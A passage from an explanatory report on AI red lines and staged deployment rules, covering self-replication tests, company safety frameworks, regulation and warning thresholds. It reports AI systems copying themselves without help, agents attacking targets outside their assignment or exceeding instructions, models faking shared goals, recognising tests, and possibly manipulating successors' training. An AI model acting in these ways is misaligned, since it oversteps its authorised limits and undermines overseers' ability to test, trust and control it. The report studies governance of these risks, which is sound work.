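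The Paris Call followed on 9 November, and this time companies signed too. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that developers promised to create ways of interrupting their models and to let independent experts evaluate them. Governments and companies also agreed to look for loss of control in their evaluations and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. The promise to build an off switch resembles one of the Global Call's examples. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French safety group that helped organise the Global Call, said the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

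President Emmanuel Macron later told a summit in Barbados that the signatories included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to get access to markets. At the same summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to "begin discussions" on a framework for AI risk (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Guterres wanted the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timetable runs well past the Global Call's deadline.

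The UN's divided vote on AI governance is a poor basis for a common list of prohibitions. In late November, a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Russia proposed the draft, and the United States and the European Union objected. It covers only non-military AI and concerns the UN's role and human rights. The full Assembly takes it up in December.

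The oldest of these negotiations, on autonomous weapons, has gone no better after well over a decade of talks. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that on 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The treaty body works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

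### Self-replication

Self-replication should be one of the easier red lines to enforce, because an AI has either copied itself or it hasn't. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts it with power-seeking, whose harmful forms are hard to distinguish from an agent's ordinary search for a faster computer.

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing statement, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models could copy themselves without human help. They gave each model software that let it operate a computer, told it to copy itself and then left it alone. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in nine of ten. Neither was the most capable model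 of its day, and anyone could download either one.

The task was easier than it sounds because the models had access to their own files and nobody was trying to stop them from making a copy. The experiment showed that a model could carry out the steps without help, which was new. It did not show that a model could escape from a company's secure servers or keep running once people started looking for it.

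*RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: getting resources such as money and computing power, getting the model's files out, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine groups. The models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving quickly.

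The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported success rates of about 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023, but described success under real conditions as unlikely. Developers have since released much more capable models. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication but has not published the results.

The Fudan team said the line had been crossed, and the British institute said there was no credible threat. Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. The published red lines differ in the same way. Under the Beijing statement, no system should "be able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance, so a test that demonstrates the ability is enough to show a breach. Under the World Economic Forum's version, systems must not "autonomously create copies of themselves",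 so a copy that researchers asked for in their laboratory may not count.

Even a perfect definition would not have led to action. The Beijing statement's signatories were scientists speaking for themselves, and no government had adopted their red line. The Fudan team had no regulator to report a breach to, and nobody had said what should happen to a model that failed. Nobody had decided what score counted as crossing the line either, so a rise from 5% to 60% crossed no agreed threshold. Llama and Qwen had also already been released, so it was too late to recall them.

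A rule that passes the four tests might read: "If a model completes all four parts of the government's replication test in any of ten attempts, the developer must tell the regulator within two days and suspend outside access until an independent reviewer approves new safeguards." The numbers are invented, and experts could dispute every one of them, but they would do so before the test result came in. The rule would set a capability threshold because no one can test directly for a behaviour that a model has not yet shown.

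### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can define the most important red lines. Russell answered at a forum in Hong Kong that defining safety as a whole would be even harder (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). A general-purpose system can go wrong in too many ways to list, but people can write down some things they definitely don't want it to do. The OECD article suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them.

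The method has not yet worked for power-seeking. The article suggests forbidding any action that leaves a system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that installs a useful program would break that rule. The article allows for a list of special cases, but if the list is long enough, people will again need the case-by-case judgment that the line was meant to replace.

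A strict line may also be impossible to comply with. Russell thinks governments can reasonably ask developers to show, before release, that a system won't cross the lines. The OECD article says the developers of today's language models probably couldn't prove this, because nobody understands the models well enough and users can trick them. It concludes that developers should build different systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant has to prove that the plant is safe whether or not anyone knows how to build a safe one.

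That argument is consistent, but it amounts to a ban on the leading models, and its supporters should say so. Millions of people already use these models, so people would lose far more from a ban than from the refusal of a licence for a plant that nobody has built. Regulators could accept test results instead of proof, as they could under the strong precautionary principle, but the guarantee would be much weaker.

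Developers and governments may also move a line when they reach it. The 22 leaders who signed the September call said that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real computers, which is on the World Economic Forum's list of forbidden behaviours, but no agreed consequence followed. The OECD article argues that the required level of safety depends on what people need for their protection, not on what developers can manage. This is a good reason not to let developers set the lines, but not a reason never to change them, since some early lines will turn out to be badly drawn. A simple safeguard is to apply any relaxation only to future models, so that nobody can loosen a rule to clear a model that has just failed it.

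Rivals who don't sign are the hardest problem. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed a non-binding pledge, and the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants limits but fears being the only one to accept them (Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*).

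The Global Call's organisers answer that even hostile countries share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries agreed during the Cold War, and the Mine Ban Treaty, which went ahead without the largest military powers. Both examples are weaker than they look. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to look for it. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. The campaign's better example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But AI models are much easier to hide than chemical stockpiles, so a treaty would need a way to check compliance, and nobody has yet agreed on one.

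Countries could put pressure on companies that stay outside an agreement by restricting their market access, as both Macron and the Beijing signatories propose. This would work best on companies that sell to many countries, and hardly at all on military programmes or models that people can download for free.

Finally, a line can make everything short of it look safe. If a developer must stop when a model scores 50% on a test, a score of 49% reassures managers even though the danger is almost the same. Developers may also train or test their models in ways that keep them just under the limit. Russell and his colleagues recommend built-in safeguards in case the evidence of safety is wrong, and say their list is incomplete. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, likewise offers his lines as examples. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* (2024),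 he wants them to bind the people behind AI as well as the systems, and to form part of a wider effort to manage AI's effects.

The yellow lines in the Shanghai framework help with near misses, because a developer has to add oversight before its model reaches the red line. Dangers for which nobody has drawn a line still need an entry and an owner in the risk register.

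## Writing staged deployment rules

A developer may pass a capability threshold once it has the required safeguards. The threshold protects people only if someone has decided what those safeguards are, who checks them and what happens if they aren't ready. Developers usually set these terms with an if-then commitment, a promise that "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his version, the developer also delays release, or even development, if the safeguard isn't ready.

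People who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can agree on such a rule. If the sceptics are right, the developer has paid for little more than some tests. The rules suit sudden, preventable catastrophes. For harms that build up through many small incidents, Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for problems and react to them.

### Building a rule step by step

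Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He starts with a tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the rule. In this example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky specifies that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Without such details, two testers could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had the capability.

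The ideal test would give the model to people like this and see whether they succeed more often than people without it. Some of them would then be making real weapons, so testers have to use substitutes. They can run a trial with harmless organisms, as Hong and colleagues did with 153 novices, but this takes months. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model in a chat, note where novices need the most help, and write quick questions about those points to test real models. The easiest substitute is to give the model a written exam in biology or chemistry.

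Passing an exam is much easier than building a weapon, so a model that does badly on the exam probably can't help anyone build one, while a good result is only weak evidence that it can. Leading models now do well on such exams, so developers have to either pay for harder tests or assume that their models are dangerous.

Any test can miss abilities that appear only with better instructions, further training or extra tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards required before the model clearly reaches the tripwire. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure a year later because nobody could confidently predict the right buffer. In its log of policy revisions (2026), it admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish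 the buffer.

The safeguards in this example have to stop users from getting the dangerous advice and stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Karnofsky suggests using a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test whether users can get the advice. The developer may rely on the safeguards only if the red team fails. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who gets access, filters that scan requests and answers immediately, slower checks afterwards, and quick repairs when somebody finds a way around the filters.

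The following rule is invented, but it fills in every part.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can guide a science graduate with $50,000 and six months through making a catastrophic biological weapon |
| Test | A laboratory trial with harmless organisms, using the model without its filters |
| Threshold | The safeguards are due unless the trial rules out a doubling of novices' success rate |
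| Safeguard | An outside red team fails to get the forbidden advice in 500 hours, and the servers holding the weights pass a security audit |
| Who decides | The head of safety, by name and in writing |
| Who can overrule | Only the board's safety committee, which must publish its reasons before the release |
| If the safeguard is not ready | No outside access and no further training of this model |

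The threshold puts the burden of proof on the developer. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not rule out a doubling, so this rule would have required the safeguards even though the main result showed no benefit from AI. If the rule had required safeguards only when the trial found a doubling, the developer could have released the model without them and would have had a reason to run a small, cheap trial instead of a large one.

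### From training to open weights

A model usually passes through five stages, and at each stage, more people can use it or the developer has less power to withdraw it. A rule that starts at public release does not cover the first three stages.

During training, the main dangers are theft and a model that acts outside its test environment. The developer needs secure servers, an isolated environment and a way to stop the run.

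The next stage is internal use, where employees may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product and increasingly use models to build later models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that a model in this position could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. A developer therefore needs to monitor the model's actions and have people review its code. The developer also needs a rule for when internal use can start, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before that step.

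The first people outside the developer to use the model are a limited group of testers. The developer knows who they are and can give some of them, such as security researchers, a version with weaker filters. Once the model is released to paying customers, the developer has to assume that some are malicious, but it can still block a user or withdraw the model.

With open weights, the developer can do neither, and users can strip out the safety training. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding open release of any model that has reached the tripwire. He adds that open models bring large benefits, so some risks may justify tighter security but not a ban on open release. Since the developer's filters won't stay in place, the rule for this stage should depend on what the model can do after someone has retrained it to be harmful.

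#### Drug trials

Drug companies also widen access in steps. In the United States, a new drug typically goes first to 20 to 100 people, then to a few hundred, then to up to 3,000, and doctors keep reporting side effects after it goes on sale. Early trials catch common problems and miss rare ones, as do early, limited releases of AI systems.

Suppose 200 testers make 5,000 requests in total and get no dangerous answers. The developer can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. If customers later make 100 million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 60,000 dangerous answers a day. Even this assumes that customers behave like testers, when some users will work hard to get a dangerous answer.

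A drug also stays the same after approval, but a developer can update a model overnight or connect it to new tools. The biggest difference is that a government agency decides whether a drug moves to the next stage, while most AI developers make that decision themselves.

### Three company policies

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which a developer sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Eight of the 20 companies that promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

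The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 version with OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so OpenAI's column may soon be out of date.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control |
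| Safeguards | Company plans for each threshold, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry | In place before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Security levels, and a safety case before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | Internal governance bodies |
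| Allowance for rivals | Promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | Some recommendations assume that the whole industry adopts them |

Karnofsky had suggested that companies include such allowances as "escape clauses", because a careful developer could otherwise fall behind a careless one. These clauses also weaken the rule in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

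At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks from rival models. The trust is an oversight body that can appoint four of the company's seven directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces to do this during a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so the founders would lose a lot of money if a delay hurt the share price.

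### Anthropic's precaution and its retreat

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which made the model's weights harder to steal and its filters harder to evade. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but Zhang and colleagues explain that it added the protections because it could not clearly rule this out. The policy then in force required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold before releasing it without these safeguards.

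Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic abandoned that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others kept developing AI without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

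Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards. Neither situation covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably when a pledge to delay would matter most. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

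The argument resembles "if we don't, someone worse will". In the invented release decision, this argument justified releasing the model only if the release kept the rival's model off the market. Anthropic claims instead that staying at the frontier lets it do safety research and influence other companies. This may be true, but it would justify almost any release. To its credit, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of its rivals' capabilities and safeguards whenever it relies on such reasoning.

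Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic AI risks. He feared that dropping clear yes-or-no thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows so gradually that no single step provokes a reaction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on for important decisions.

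*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also means the original pledge offered less protection than it seemed to. Outsiders should read other companies' pledges with this in mind.

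#### The threshold in November 2026

In February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the new policy. It also relayed a claim by CASRAI, a research-administration organisation, that Anthropic had changed its filing for the share sale. According to CASRAI, Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and now writes that it "has met" it. Techkoll is a Swedish news site whose articles are machine-written, so this is weak evidence until Anthropic's own documents confirm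 it.

One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the fastest sustained rate of progress from before it contributed much to the work. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means getting two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This may not be the same measure, but it is also evidence that AI is speeding up progress.

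If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review whenever it removes important information from a risk report about such models. Whether it must also delay depends on its rivals. Dario Amodei went further when he rang the opening bell on 19 November and promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe. The people who enforce the written policy will go by its text, which contains no such unconditional promise.

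### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026, as a precaution. Seven months later, it had a model at "Critical", the highest level. The steps in between show how a staged rule can work when a developer is unsure.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is at the Critical level | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls |
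| 1 September | Astra is at the Critical level | The full cyber capabilities, which only a small group of testers could use |
| 3 September | The rollout can begin | Early access, which went to selected organisations, and advanced cyber requests, which the public version refuses |
| 28 September (press report) | GPT-6.1 Astra does not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release of GPT-6.1 planned for October |

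Reuters reported the August warning in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI restricted its own staff before it was sure of the model's level, so the rule worked at the internal stage, where many policies are weakest. It also paused some training that month. Axios described the September limits in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT users and business customers within days of the first rollout.

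The public version depends heavily on its filters. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The filters guard against customers who request something dangerous, but it is less clear how well they work when the model starts an attack nobody requested. The institute reported the test results 25 days after the rollout began.

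OpenAI's written rules used to be stricter. In the version Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI scored a model's risk again after adding safeguards. It would release the model only if the new score was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. To release a model at the critical level, OpenAI would therefore have had to show that its safeguards lowered the risk by two levels. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI no longer gives a second score and instead judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI has also changed how it defines the levels, so it is uncertain whether the old rule would have stopped Astra.

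GPT-6.1 is a more encouraging case, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because the model tended to exceed its instructions. A rule based only on capabilities would not have caught this, since a less capable model can also be disobedient. Rules for AI agents therefore need tests of both what a model can do and what it does when nobody has told it to misbehave. In mid-November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Techkoll headline.

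### Safety cases

OpenAI proposed in September that developers make a safety case before they start a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. The developer has to explain why its safeguards are enough, rather than only check that it has installed the ones listed in a fixed rule.

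Anthropic's August risk report is close to a safety case. It uses eight numbered claims to argue that Anthropic's models won't cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Three of these claims are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. A critic can dispute one claim and see how much of the argument still holds.

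The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four weaker ones. For example, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its specific training methods produced the problem. Four weak arguments can support a strong conclusion, but only if the same mistake wouldn't undermine all of them. Anthropic may be making such a mistake if models recognise tests more often than it believes, a possibility it lists among its limitations. Its tests of earlier models may then be as misleading as its tests of the latest ones.

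A safety case made before training can't rely on tests of the finished model. The developer can instead forecast capabilities from earlier models, show that the training environment is isolated, and prove that staff can stop the run. OpenAI's incidents support making the case this early, because its agents have caused trouble during tests and training, before any release decision. But forecasts are the weakest part of the argument, and someone has to be able to reject it. Anthropic moved from lists of safeguards to "strong arguments" because it found lists too rigid, and it admits that people may judge the same argument very differently. It concludes that third parties should decide which arguments are adequate, probably under government regulation.

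### What binds developers

Companies can rewrite their policies whenever they like, but several governments now require them to have one. Zhang and colleagues compare the main rules.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic capabilities and what it will do when a model passes a threshold. Breaking a published promise can therefore be illegal. Developers must also report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has added a law on audits.

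Neither California nor New York specifies where developers must set their thresholds, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly.

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies more of what a rule must contain. It covers the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before selling a model, a developer defines risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The developer also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier it has defined. This makes the developer write part of the rule before it has a finished model to defend.

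Signing the *Code* is voluntary, but a developer of a model with systemic risk that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

Under measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register the model and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable. A recommended national standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test. Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules mostly concern content and ordinary security. A model could pass without anyone checking whether it could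 help make a biological weapon, and the assessment does not cover internal use before the public launch. They recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks and requiring frontier developers to have a safety policy.

#### The White House accord

In September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

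The accord covers companies in several states and calls for outside auditors, which SB 53 does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators who work inside AI companies. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, whereas a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law under SB 53, even if no federal official objects.

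### Who checks the developers?

Critics object that companies set their own thresholds, grade themselves and rewrite rules that become inconvenient. They can find good examples in Anthropic's record, partly because Anthropic publishes more of its revisions than most companies do.

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its level 3 protections, it narrowed their security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and employees under a foreign state's control. Anthropic argued that novices were much more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. The reasoning may be sound, but the timing looks bad. If Anthropic had been allowed to loosen rules only for future models, it would have had to meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4 or hold the model back.

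Other revisions made the policy stricter or more open. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July it made its threshold for automated research harder to cross, deciding that the threshold would not apply if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. If the November reports are right, Anthropic crossed the threshold anyway within about four months.

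Companies also assess their own work. In October, Anthropic declared that it had reached a goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic had set the goal itself, and it also ran the comparison and judged the result.

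An outside audit can correct this kind of grading. Anthropic bars its reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and asks them to publish their disagreements. METR has questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk is low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving a report, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments before it acts. Unless the rule requires a release to wait for the audit, the audit may come too late to stop that release, though it can still improve the next decision.

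Auditors also have to work with the rule they are given. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what commitments people would have written in 2020. They might have called for a halt if an AI pretended to share its developers' goals, and models have since done this or come close. The post argues that companies should honour the rules they would have written then. Nobody can know exactly what those rules would have been. But an auditor could keep every old threshold on file and report which ones the latest model has crossed, making it easier to see whether a company is gradually loosening its rules.

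Law is supposed to stop companies from rewriting their promises, but it can only do this for the promises it covers. Anthropic says it handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy may not break the law. Mowshowitz quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal use. A regulator or customer should ask a developer which of its documents is legally enforceable, then check whether that document covers the stages before release.

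The penalties are small too. California's maximum fine is about $1 million, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale. Listing its shares may have given Anthropic a stronger incentive to be accurate, because American law punishes companies for misleading investors. This helps to make companies admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't make them stop.

Both leading American companies say they want binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, Reuters reported. Amodei has since proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control of the overall pace. The details of such a law matter more than its headings. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz doubted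 that it was better than no law. Amodei now says he opposes overriding state laws broadly, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A national law would add the most if it let someone outside the company block a model's release. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for ignoring its own framework, but doesn't let it block a release.

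## Setting warning signs and lead times

The lead time is the time between a warning and the point when a promised safeguard is working. It can last months, because the developer may have to secure servers, train staff and test filters. If the warning comes only when a model already has the dangerous capability, the developer must either stop for the whole lead time or continue without the safeguard. Developers therefore need warning signs they can measure well before a model has that capability.

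### Signs of capability, behaviour and damage

A good warning sign changes before the harm occurs, can be measured often, and is hard for the model or its developer to game, but few signs do well on all three.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share their models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers can track it during the first stage of training, long before they have a product to release. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that, in OpenAI's own figures, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. METR's measurements show that, over most of that period, the length of the software tasks OpenAI's models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under four minutes of skilled human work to about three and a half hours. An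 alarm based on perplexity alone would have missed this progress because it came mostly from later stages of training.

Test scores and laboratory trials are signs of capability. They usually come first, since a model must be able to do harm before it does any, but they don't show whether anyone will use the ability. Behavioural signs include a model cheating on tests or exceeding its permissions. Incidents such as attacks and accidents are the most convincing signs, but they come last.

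A trigger based on damage suits only harms that start small. An anticipatory trigger requires action when a capability or behaviour reaches a set level, even if nobody has been hurt.

Damage in one field can also be an early sign of danger in another. The group of Chinese and Western scientists behind the Beijing statement met again in London in April 2026 and warned that, within a year, people with minimal resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, published the text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists expected biological misuse to follow more slowly and treated the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning of it. They asked governments and developers to agree on cyber thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release, and to write them into a legal agreement.

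After Xi Jinping called for early-warning systems in April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk noted that China's new AI safety association had already named "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic risks among its priorities. However, a threshold marks the point where the safeguard must already be working, so the alarm has to go off below it.

### Working out the alarm level

How far below depends on how fast the capability grows. Suppose it doubles at a steady rate. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test, so nobody notices until the next one. The developer then needs the whole lead time to get the safeguard working. During the test interval and the lead time together, the capability multiplies by 2^((lead time + test interval)/doubling time). It must not pass the threshold before the safeguard is ready, so:

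alarm level = threshold × 2^(−(lead time + test interval)/doubling time)

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 160 hours, meaning that a model can complete tasks that would take a skilled person about a month of full-time work. The safeguard takes eight months to build and the developer tests every four months, so the alarm needs a lead time of 12 months. If capability doubles every four months, it will double three times in that period, so the alarm should be set at an eighth of the threshold, or 20 hours.

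The table gives the alarm level in hours for three doubling times and three states of preparation.

| Doubling time | 8 months' lead time, tests every 4 months | 8 months' lead time, monthly tests | 2 months' lead time, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 | 19 | 79 |
| 4 months | 20 | 34 | 95 |
| 7 months | 49 | 66 | 119 |

A developer that has built most of a safeguard in advance can wait much longer before acting. A government gets the same benefit when it spends money on making late action more likely to work.

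The lead time should also include the time it takes to run the test and analyse the results. This is usually at least one or two weeks for METR's software tests. It was about half a year for the laboratory trial with 153 novices, so a developer that relied on such trials would need to set its alarm threshold far lower.

The formula works only for something that grows fairly steadily. Cheating rates and incident counts can jump from one model to the next, and disobedience has no known doubling time. For these signs, a unit can instead set a simple count as the threshold, such as one confirmed case of an agent leaving its test environment, and decide in advance who must investigate.

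### What METR can measure

The hours in this example refer to METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of software tasks and runs a model six times on each task. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, so a 20-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 20 hours. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

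*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The change of tasks alone would have lowered the alarm threshold in the example from about 16 hours to 9.

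A more basic problem with the 20-hour alarm is that a developer using the tasks METR had in May 2026 could not have reliably told whether a model had reached it. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a notice from that month that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Only 31 of them took people eight hours or more.

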